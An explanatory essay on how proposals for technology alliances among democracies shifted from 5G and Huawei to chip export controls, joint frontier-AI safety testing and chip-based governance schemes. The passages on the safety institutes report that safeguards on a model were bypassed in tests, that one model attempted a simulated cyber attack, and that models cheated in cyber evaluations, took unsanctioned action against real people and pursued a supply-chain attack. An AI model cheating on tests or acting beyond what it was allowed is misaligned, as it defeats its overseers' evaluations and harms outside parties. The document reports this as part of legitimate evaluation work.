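# How proposals for technology alliances among democracies turned to frontier AI after 2023

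## What democratic technology alliances were for in the 5G era, 2019 to 2022

A technology alliance of democracies is a group of democratic governments that coordinate how they make, buy, sell and regulate advanced technology. Most have existed only as proposals from think tanks, commissions and ministers, and the word "alliance" in their titles seldom implies a promise of mutual defence. The idea drew wide attention between 2019 and 2022, while the United States and several allies argued over whether the Chinese company Huawei should help build their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, think tanks, governments and AI companies revived the idea and refocused it on the most capable AI models, the chips and data centres they depend on, and the risks they carry.

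### Why Huawei caused alarm

5G networks carry data faster than earlier networks and connect far more devices, including vehicles, factory machines and medical equipment, so a fault or hostile act can do more damage than interrupting phone calls. In *The Security of 5G* (2020), the UK House of Commons Defence Committee summed up the risk as "espionage, sabotage or system failure" and thought Huawei's presence made it worse.

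The MPs based part of their case on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. British cyber security officials told them that successive governments had assumed Beijing could compel any company based in China. If so, finding no hidden access in the equipment would not remove the risk, because Beijing could still order the company to help later. The MPs also pointed to Huawei's state subsidies and its ownership through a trade union body. Huawei replied that its employees owned the whole company and that state aid gave it no unfair advantage.

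Australia had acted on the legal argument first. In August 2018 the Australian Government (2018) warned carriers against vendors likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", and said it had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough. According to *5G and National Security*, a paper from the Brussels trade-policy institute ECIPE, the statement named no country but implicitly banned Chinese firms, and China's Ministry of Commerce soon protested.

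Britain believed for longer that it could manage the problem. According to the Atlantic Council's *The UK is forging a 5G club of democracies to avoid reliance*, a British assessment of March 2019 found "significantly increased risk" in the way Huawei developed software, but the government let the company into less sensitive parts of the network. In January 2020 ministers barred high-risk vendors from the network's core and limited them to 35 per cent of the access network, which links devices to masts.

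This compromise ended because the United States cut Huawei off in May 2020 from products that relied on American semiconductor technology. British experts concluded that Huawei would have to reorganise its supply chain around substitutes they did not trust, and that they could no longer vouch for its equipment. In July, the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and an order for operators to remove the rest by the end of 2027.

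The ban followed months of what the MPs called covert and overt threats from China, including hints about trade and Chinese investment in British nuclear power. It left British operators dependent on two suppliers, Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden. Britain buys too small a share of the world's telecoms equipment to create a new supplier on its own, so it had a practical reason to act with other democracies.

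### Four plans for a coalition

In May 2020 *The Times* reported that Britain was proposing a "D10" made up of the G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, Germany, France and Italy) plus Australia, India and South Korea. According to SecurityWeek's account of the story, one option was to channel investment into existing telecoms companies in the ten countries. The Atlantic Council's *From the G7 to a D10* (2021) traces the name to a US-Canadian policy planning dialogue of 2008. The House of Commons Defence Committee supported the British version in principle but complained that "it is not yet clear what the purpose of this alliance is". In their reply, which the committee published that December, ministers made no specific commitment and wrote that different groupings suited different issues.

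Jared Cohen, who ran Google's Jigsaw unit, and Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a group with a wider remit in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). Their "T-12" would bring together democracies with strong technology sectors and be as informal as the early G7. Members would begin by comparing their assessments of supply chains and Chinese 5G equipment, and would agree on standards for uses of technology such as facial recognition. Later they might lend developing countries money for trusted 5G equipment and jointly control exports of chipmaking machines.

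The most detailed plan, *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020), came out in the same month, October 2020. It made thirteen recommendations for an alliance of ten countries and the European Union, which would have a small secretariat, decide by consensus and operate without a treaty. It called on members to diversify supply chains, protect critical technologies, finance digital infrastructure abroad, and resist Chinese influence over technical standards. It also proposed a consortium to share the cost of new chip factories, each costing $10 billion to $20 billion.

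In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018, reached similar conclusions in its final report of March 2021. The report's chapter on allies, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition that would align policy in seven areas, including standards, joint research, data-sharing, export controls and talent. Its members would also coordinate foreign aid to give poorer countries an alternative to digital infrastructure made in China.

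None of these plans was carried out as proposed. By September 2021, the G7 had issued a statement on AI and standards, and the United States and the European Union had set up a Trade and Technology Council. But according to the commentary on CNAS's *Unite technodemocracies* (2021), the technologically advanced democracies still had no forum where they could coordinate as a group.

### AI as one item in a list

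AI appears on almost every page of these texts, usually alongside other technologies. Cohen and Fontaine wrote of "AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, and next-generation telecommunications", and Rasser and colleagues used the same list in the same order. Even the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) urged the United States to see its AI efforts as part of a broader competition across a range of emerging technologies.

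The proposals' longer discussions of AI itself were mostly about surveillance. Cohen and Fontaine's example was CloudWalk, a Chinese company helping Zimbabwe develop a national facial recognition system. Rasser and colleagues worried that Chinese firms were selling policing systems to fragile states, collecting biometric data in the process, and shaping facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. They proposed that members first agree on norms for surveillance technology, partly because the democracies used it so differently.

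Governments dealt with AI and 5G separately. *Two New Democratic Coalitions on 5G and AI Technologies* (Basu and Sherman, 2020) compared the D10 with the Global Partnership on AI, which its founding members launched in June 2020 with a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. The D10 focused on who supplies equipment and had a definite target, Huawei. The partnership had working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, but did not yet have a work plan. Governments thus treated 5G as a question of supply and AI as a matter of principles and research, two concerns that the frontier-AI proposals later combined.

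### Frontier models, compute and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and analyse data, whereas a facial recognition system does only one job. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

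Training an AI model takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply, and running the model for users takes more. The AI stack is all the layers AI depends on: minerals, energy, chips, data centres, models and applications.

Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. They cannot recall the copies. Other developers keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, which they can refuse or withdraw.

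An advanced chip crosses several borders before it reaches a data centre. Typically an American company designs it and a factory in Taiwan makes it, using machines from a handful of specialist firms. Rasser and colleagues estimated that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States produced 90 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment. Throughout these years, the Dutch company ASML was the only seller of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. A step like this is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or countries can perform it that they can deny it to others.

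Governments exploit chokepoints mainly through export controls, rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to certain countries or buyers. The American measure against Huawei in May 2020 was one such control. After 120 days, companies that designed or made chips for Huawei's equipment would need a licence to use American machinery, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. The rule therefore applied to factories outside the United States that used American tools. In October 2022, the United States used similar methods against China's advanced computing as a whole.

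### Five questions for comparing the proposals

Five questions bring out how the 5G-era plans differ from one another and from those that followed ChatGPT:

- What is the shared good, the thing members would gain together and could hardly get alone?
- What is the lever over outsiders?
- Who may join, and by what test?
- What do companies do?
- What dangers, apart from a rival's advantage, would the group manage?

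Technology alliances in the 5G era were meant to give members equipment they could trust, from more than two or three sellers. Several authors hoped to achieve this through open radio access networks. Operators usually had to buy a mobile network's antennas, base stations and software from one vendor, because one company's parts did not work with another's. Open interfaces would let operators mix parts and let newcomers enter the market with a single component. Britain set aside an initial £250 million to diversify its suppliers. The alliances were also meant to give members influence over technical standards. Rasser and colleagues argued that Chinese delegates often had to back a candidate chosen in advance, and that this bloc voting, along with subsidised submissions, had helped Huawei gain a much larger share of the essential patents in 5G than it had held in 4G.

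In telecoms, the democracies had leverage as customers because they could refuse to buy Chinese equipment. They could also outvote China in standards bodies or lend to third countries that bought from other suppliers. These measures worked only if the democracies acted together, which they did not do, at least at first. Basu and Sherman noted that Australia had sided with the United States against Huawei while South Korea had imposed no ban, and that no other member's trade relations with China were as hostile as America's.

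In chip-making equipment the positions were reversed, with democracies selling and China buying. Rasser and colleagues recommended common restrictions on sales to China. They also held that no country dominated any technology enough to achieve its aims through export controls alone. Events that summer fit this claim poorly, since a rule that Washington wrote by itself had just led Britain to reverse its policy on Huawei within two months. Still, NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, part of the same final report, observed that the US government had no framework of principles for such decisions.

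Membership depended on both democracy and technological strength. *Common Code* asked for a large economy, broad technological capability, commitment to liberal democratic values and human rights, and existing defence and intelligence ties. Later entrants would need the founders' unanimous consent. Eight countries appear on the lists for the D10, the T-12 and *Common Code*: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Cohen and Fontaine's T-12 also included Finland and Sweden, the homes of Nokia and Ericsson, but left the Netherlands, the home of ASML, for a later round. Only *Common Code* made the Netherlands a founder. It left out India, which was on the other two lists, because Indian officials had seemed uninterested in informal talks. Taiwan was not a founder on any of the three lists, despite its chip factories.

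A critic at the Council on Foreign Relations opposed any club of ten or twelve countries, thinking it would exclude digital "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where much of the competition with China was taking place. The critic also thought the club's agenda risked being too broad for it to deliver on any one priority. Cohen and Fontaine partly addressed the first concern, as they wanted about twenty members within five years and named Brazil and Kenya as candidates. But those countries would have joined after the founders had settled the first standards, and a swing state would most want a voice while those were being settled.

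Companies had a modest role in these plans. Governments would consult them, subsidise them and help them send full delegations to standards meetings. Cohen and Fontaine imagined business leaders attending the T-12's annual meetings, and Rasser and colleagues proposed giving companies seats in working groups but no vote. Early support was small in scale. For example, Britain planned to support the Japanese supplier NEC with a £1.6 million grant towards an open-network testbed. Rasser and colleagues recognised that controls on chip-making equipment would cost the firms that made it, and suggested the factory consortium and joint research as partial compensation.

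Besides Chinese advantage, the people proposing these alliances worried about spying and sabotage, the failure of a supplier on which everyone relied, disinformation, and the use of digital tools for repression. NSCAI warned that some democratic governments might also be tempted to use such tools in illiberal ways. The plans for a coalition hardly addressed the possibility that an AI system might itself cause serious harm, through misuse or because its makers could not control it. Cohen and Fontaine came closest, listing AI safety among the topics on which T-12 members could exchange information. They also gave it, along with climate change, as an example of a problem on which the group might cautiously try to work with illiberal states, with limits on those states' involvement.

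## Chip controls and safety testing become allied business, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States restricted sales to China of the chips that train AI models and of the machines that make those chips. In November 2023, Britain brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on the risks of frontier models. These events gave advocates of an alliance of democracies two things that the 5G-era plans had lacked, though neither event created such an alliance. The democracies now had something to withhold that China could not easily buy elsewhere, and governments had begun to see a danger in the technology itself and wanted help measuring it.

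### What the United States withheld

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, wrote the October rule and gave military reasons for it. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, the bureau believed that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" with military uses, and that advanced chips made data processing more powerful, including through AI. The bureau issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), as an interim final rule, which let it act first and collect comments afterwards.

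Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor*, a guide from an American research laboratory, called the controls unprecedented and divided them into four parts:

- New entries on the US control list, so that exporters needed a licence to send China certain advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment.
- Foreign direct product rules, which extend American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology.
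- End-use controls, which apply to goods that are not on the list if the exporter knows they are going to a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip factory.
- Limits on what US citizens, residents and companies may do to help such factories.

Washington had used the second of these devices against a single company, Huawei, in 2020, and now applied it to a class of technology and a whole country.

The controls targeted compute because governments can track it more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Researchers publish methods, and much of the training data comes from the public internet, but chips are physical goods. A developer needs thousands of them, and very few firms can make the best ones. A government that licenses those firms can slow a rival's training without knowing anything about the rival's models.

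For the first year, China could lawfully buy most of what the chip controls were meant to deny it. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, which matter because developers split the training of a large model across many chips at once. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, slowed the connections and kept selling to China. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the US government concluded the slightly weaker chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the government extended the controls to a much larger set of chips and machines.

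### Why Dutch and Japanese consent mattered

The United States could apply its October rule to a Taiwanese chip factory without asking Taiwan, because the factory used American tools. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* explained that the rule's foreign reach covered chips but not the machines for making them. To restrict the machines, the White House had to persuade the governments of the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron and Nikon.

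CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* gives two reasons why the United States needed the two countries. Some kinds of equipment had no American maker, so an American ban could not cover them. For the rest, Dutch and Japanese firms might take over the sales that American firms had given up. American toolmakers would then have lost their Chinese customers without much effect on China.

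Japan and the Netherlands had reasons of their own to agree. According to GZERO Media's *Biden enlists Japan, Netherlands to fight US-China chips war*, both saw China as a security threat and accepted the principle behind the controls. The United States could also threaten them, because almost every product in the chip supply chain depends on some American contribution. The Dutch had already been restricting exports to China since 2018, when they began keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023).

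In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal on semiconductor export controls. None of them published a text. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials thought "understanding" was a better word, since the governments had yet to work out some details. In March the Dutch and Japanese announced national rules, which took effect that summer and autumn. The Dutch added some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser patterns than its extreme ultraviolet ones, to their controls. Japan listed 23 types of equipment. Neither government named China, and neither adopted limits like the American ones on what its nationals could do for Chinese factories.

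This episode partly supports Rasser and colleagues, who had doubted that any country could get its way through export controls alone. CSIS thought the United States could reshape China's chip industry by itself in the short term, but that over a longer period the policy "could have backfired disastrously" if Japan and the Netherlands had filled the gap.

The deal also differed from all the 5G-era plans in having only three members, no secretariat and no statement of democratic values. Each member was included because of the factories on its territory. The Netherlands, which was not among the founders of Cohen and Fontaine's T-12, was one of the two countries whose cooperation Washington needed most.

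### Why 5G methods did not carry over

The United States had no leading maker of 5G network equipment when it asked allies to give up a cheap Chinese supplier for Nokia, Ericsson or Samsung. Like Britain and Australia, it was a worried customer, and the remedy was to find more sellers. In AI, American companies had the leading models and chip designs and the largest cloud computing businesses, so allies were customers of the United States.

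The old methods fitted this situation badly. Refusing to buy Chinese equipment had hurt Huawei because Huawei wanted to sell abroad. It would have done little against Chinese AI in 2022, when China wanted to buy chips from the democracies. Votes in standards bodies also mattered less, because a language model can run without a common standard. A phone made in one country must work on a network in another, so whoever shapes the standard for phones gains a market.

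Open radio access networks were meant to bring in more vendors, but export controls on chips work best when one or two firms control a chokepoint. Every new entrant outside the group weakens those controls. An ally that buys American chips may reasonably want the diversity of suppliers that Washington recommended in telecoms, but if it built or found an alternative, it would reduce the leverage that the controls depend on. A country that controls a scarce good can also ration it among its friends, as the United States proposed to do with AI chips in January 2025.

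European governments noticed their dependence on the United States. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described European scepticism about this reliance as "neither irrational nor hostile" and as a response to an imbalance that had built up over time. In the Huawei years, American officials had similarly warned Europeans that a Chinese supplier's goodwill did not guarantee against what its government might later order it to do. The cases differ because American courts can review what the American government demands of its companies, but a buyer with no alternative is exposed in both.

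Official language changed slowly. In May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, the U.S. State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* still put telecoms first among its plans for infrastructure. The department wanted allies to build networks with products from "trusted suppliers" that operate mainly in countries with independent courts, and it opposed any supplier under an authoritarian government's control. It promoted open radio access networks to emerging economies and drew on a $500 million fund that Congress had created for secure telecoms networks and semiconductor supply chains. By then, some of the cooperation proposed in the 5G era had come about on a small scale. Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States had formed a Global Coalition on Telecommunications in October 2023, and ten countries had endorsed principles for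 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, in February 2024.

The department wrote about AI differently, describing a technological revolution that might move faster than the internet had and warning that in agreeing common rules "we will not have the luxury of time". Its AI proposals concerned shared principles, codes of conduct and the science of measuring advanced systems. It discussed cloud services and data centres in the chapter on infrastructure, where it complained that some close trading partners were threatening to shut out American providers. In the chapter on data and digital governance, it objected to a "digital sovereignty narrative" that some allies had embraced. The document therefore contained both parts of the later frontier-AI proposals, but the department had not connected them. It treated data centres as a trade and security matter, much like 5G masts, and AI as a matter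 of governance, as governments had done in 2020.

It was also open to governments that were not democracies, so long as they accepted its aims. In the preface, Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to work with "any country or actor" committed to open, safe and secure technology that fosters democratic societies. The State Department called this approach "digital solidarity", a willingness to pursue shared goals and help one another.

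### Hiroshima and Bletchley

The safety track began in July 2023, when seven leading AI developers gave President Biden voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency. Eight more followed in September. The G7 then took up the same approach through the Hiroshima process, which Japan led as that year's chair, and in October its leaders published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. As the U.S. State Department summarised it, developers should look for risks before and after releasing a system, report its capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect the system against theft and insider threats, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

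The code had no enforcement behind it. The 5G-era plans had mostly treated companies as suppliers to subsidise or consult, but with the code, G7 governments wanted to change how companies behaved. They had no rival vendor to exclude and were asking firms, nearly all of them American, to be careful.

Britain's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 included countries outside the G7, and the most disputed question was whether to invite China. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and an instrument of national security. Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the world's leading AI powers. China's vice-minister of science and technology attended. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration,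 which encouraged developers of frontier AI to be open and accountable about risks.

The organisers dealt with the objection by dividing the programme. China could join in describing the danger, but on the second day a smaller group of governments met the companies without it and agreed that states should take part in testing models before and after their release.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line roughly there. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argued that cooperation may advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information in some areas of research but do neither in others. They thought shared protocols and ways of verifying what a developer has done were among the more suitable topics. Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder to share, since a good test of whether a model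 can help make a biological weapon contains some knowledge of how to make one.

In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The agreement between the two countries didn't need a coalition or an exchange of technology.

### Testing models together

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States both announced one around the time of Bletchley. On 1 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum linking the two institutes. Claims Journal (2024) reported that they planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model. The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of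 AI Safety* also promised information sharing and staff exchanges.

Other countries copied the model. According to the ITU, Britain made agreements with Singapore in November 2024 and with Canada in June 2025. The agreement with Canada also involved the Canadian AI company Cohere. In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

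Seven of the ten countries in Britain's "D10" of 2020 are on that list. Germany and Italy take part only through the European Union, and India is absent. Singapore and Kenya would have struggled to meet the membership criteria in *Common Code*. The network wanted each member to have a public body able to contribute to the work. It never described itself as a coalition of democracies, but it did not include China.

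The British and American institutes tested two models together in late 2024, before or around their release, with the developers' agreement. *Updates on AISI's work*, the British institute's running list of its publications, dates the report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19 November and the one on OpenAI's o1 to 18 December. In the Claude test, the American institute got past the built-in safeguards it tried in most cases. In the other test, o1 did better than earlier models on the American institute's cyber tasks but worse than the best of them on the British institute's. The institutes had chosen different tasks, so their results could differ without either having made a mistake. But a government that read only one half of the report would have come away with the wrong idea of whether the model was an advance, which is the practical argument for agreeing on methods.

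In July 2025, the institutes published an exercise on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with the British and American bodies. OpenAI said that joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse, and tests of whole products for security flaws, had led to improvements. UK AISI credited the results to the depth of access the companies had given, including non-public tools and details of safeguards.

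Developers gave the institutes that access voluntarily. In the 5G era, British officials could examine Huawei's software because the company wanted to stay in the British market and ministers could shut it out. Neither the memorandum nor the network gave the institutes similar power over OpenAI or Anthropic. If a developer refused, the institutes could wait and test the public version, which was open to anyone.

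### From safety to security

The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley, ended with about sixty countries signing a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China, India and the European Union signed, but the United States and Britain, which had built the testing partnership, refused. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice-President JD Vance objected to the emphasis on safety and to European regulation of American companies. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, citing the cheap, subsidised 5G equipment and surveillance cameras they had exported.

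Their reasons differed, but the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, judged that Britain had broadly aligned itself with American instincts on AI regulation at the expense of alignment with the European Union. It linked this to a wider British shift, after Trump's re-election, from arrangements with several countries to direct dealings with Washington. That September the American and British governments signed a further agreement, a memorandum of understanding that lists AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technologies as fields for collaboration. Lists of this kind were common in 2020.

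The institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CAISI, Trump's AI Action Plan gave it the task of working with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks such as malicious hackers. In December, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

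The name changes may suggest a bigger shift than took place. All ten members stayed, the British and American bodies went on testing for biological and cyber misuse, and Australia and Canada still call their institutes safety institutes. But the purpose did narrow. At Bletchley, testing was meant to inform decisions about whether models were safe to release. By December 2025, the British government was presenting the network as a way to build public trust and so speed up adoption. In February 2026, CAISI (2026) promised to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" and for sound measurement in its discussions. An American agency may be expected to promote American interests, but a common scientific standard is worth less to the other nine members if they suspect that it favours American products.

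### Where joint testing stood in late 2026

The network's work in 2026 was mostly technical. When its members met in San Diego in December 2025, they found growing agreement on the principles of evaluation. UK AISI reported that they also agreed on the need to test whole AI systems, meaning models together with the tools and software around them, but had no settled way to do it. In July 2026 they met again in Seoul and completed the network's first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

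According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains to outside evaluators how to define what a test is for, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and keep proper logs. Much of it concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best it can do. A careless tester may report that a model cannot do something when it would have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing time. The members planned to address agents next. The guidance does not require developers to submit models or governments to act on bad results.

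Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold the details of tests on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Those details could help an attacker. They could also end up in training data, and a later model could then score well because it had already seen the answers.

On 23 July, that same month, the British and American institutes published a joint test of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to make its weights public by 27 July.

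One of their tests used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41.

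The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about twenty machines, which would take a human expert around twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone gave it access and told it to attack.

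CAISI itself qualified these results. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3, so the estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on one benchmark. They also tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which is right for comparing raw ability but overstates what the public could get from those models. The difference matters less for an open-weight model, because users can remove many safeguards themselves.

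The exercise was closer than the 2024 tests to Britain's earlier inspections of Huawei equipment, because two allies examined a Chinese product and told others what they had found. But while Britain could order Huawei's equipment out of its networks, no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. At best, defenders can learn from such a test how much time they have. The British institute estimated, also in July, that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

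Meanwhile, Britain was adding partners one at a time. In May 2026 the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced that the two countries' institutes would share research findings and information on frontier capabilities. In June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security, which gave Germany a direct link it lacked in the network. Bilateral agreements are quicker to reach and let governments share more sensitive material with the partners they trust most. They also leave smaller members of the network dependent on what the better-connected ones choose to pass on.

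Granados Hernández argued in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that London was the best place for governments to get an independent appraisal after the next AI scare. She also considers passing warnings to China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. Britain has a good claim to the role. Its institute has tested models from several companies and coordinates the network, and because no British firm leads the frontier, it has less reason than CAISI to protect a national champion.

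Yet the institute's work has become hard. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Then, during what UK AISI called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). By then it had changed its testing environment's security, and it said there was more to do.

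## Researchers design alliances around control of chips, 2024

By mid-2024, the United States and its allies were keeping advanced chips from China and preparing to test frontier models, but they ran the two efforts separately. A country buying chips did not have to promise anything about safety, and a safety institute could examine an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. Between June and September, three researchers proposed ways to combine the two efforts. Countries would receive chips, or a share of what AI produced, only if they accepted rules against catastrophic risks.

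The reasoning is that allied governments can decide who trains frontier models because the allies control the supply of advanced chips. Outsiders have a strong incentive to smuggle chips or make their own if they are only excluded, but they may prefer to accept the allies' rules if they are also offered something valuable. This works only if chips stay scarce and traceable, the leading country is willing to share, and outsiders prefer the offer to building for themselves.

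### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe modelled the plan in *Chips for Peace* (2024) on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower committed the United States to promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers, and his offer led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI before joining the Institute for Law & AI, wanted the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI in a similar way. Members of the alliance would make three commitments.

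The first was to regulate frontier AI at home, to a common standard that dealt only with global catastrophes. O'Keefe had in mind two kinds, one in which a model helped someone engineer a pathogen and one in which people lost control of AI agents running important operations. He acknowledged that the models of 2024 were of little use to bioweapon makers. Regulators would find likely developers by monitoring the largest customers of cloud computing companies, and would have models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. The agreement would not cover models without such capabilities.

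The countries that gained most from AI would also have to share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones. Those poorer members could choose among subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wanted the recipients to lead the drafting of these terms.

The third commitment was to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Members would protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, perhaps build usage limits into chips, and coordinate their export controls. At first the group might resemble COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. Later it could extend its controls to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe wanted procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone, as Washington had done when it imposed chip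 controls in October 2022.

O'Keefe presented the three commitments as a package because each makes the others easier to keep. A country that regulates alone may lose investment to one with looser rules, but the looser country is less of a threat if it cannot buy chips. Regulation and export controls both cost money, and shared benefits compensate members for it. The benefits also need protection, since a country might collect chips or model weights and then leave. He thought the scheme might depend on finding a form of help that was useful to recipients but still safe if they broke the agreement.

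He did not expect governments to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. A central organisation would write standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check the results, much as the IAEA does for nuclear safety and the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. A country that failed badly enough could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

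O'Keefe acknowledged weaknesses in the proposal. Unlike highly enriched uranium, which has few uses, AI chips have many harmless ones. Nobody knew whether inspectors could verify how a data centre used its chips at a price members would accept. Governments might be lenient with their own companies, and even more lenient with their own military projects.

He also left open whether members had to be democracies, as the 5G-era plans had required. The allies would form the core because they controlled the supply chain, but most states willing to follow the rules could join. He thought that if China built its own chip industry, the scheme would be much weaker unless it included China.

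### Belfield's four institutions

The most detailed design came from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote at the University of Cambridge in September 2024 and posted online the following July. He described four institutions and the stages by which governments might build each one:

- National laws that apply to any company training a model with more than a set amount of compute.
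- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would write common standards, check whether countries met them and help spread the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
- A public-private partnership, led by the United States and including its allies, that would train frontier models itself.

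The chips agreement borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield thought chips might be easier to control than uranium. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve one to three companies. The agreement would also leave most of the electronics trade unaffected. Belfield and his co-authors had earlier estimated that the most advanced AI chips accounted for about one in 400,000 chips.

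### One country's route to chips

A country with cheap hydroelectric power and no chip industry might want to build a large AI data centre. Under Belfield's scheme, it would first pass a law requiring companies to tell the government before training any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Several governments were already using this threshold, which is about five times his estimate of the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

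The law becomes stricter over the years. The regulator asks for a risk assessment before training begins and may withhold approval. It sets security standards to stop spies and criminals from stealing the model, makes data centres report how customers use their chips, and can delay a release if independent testers find the model too dangerous. A company that refuses to cooperate may not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

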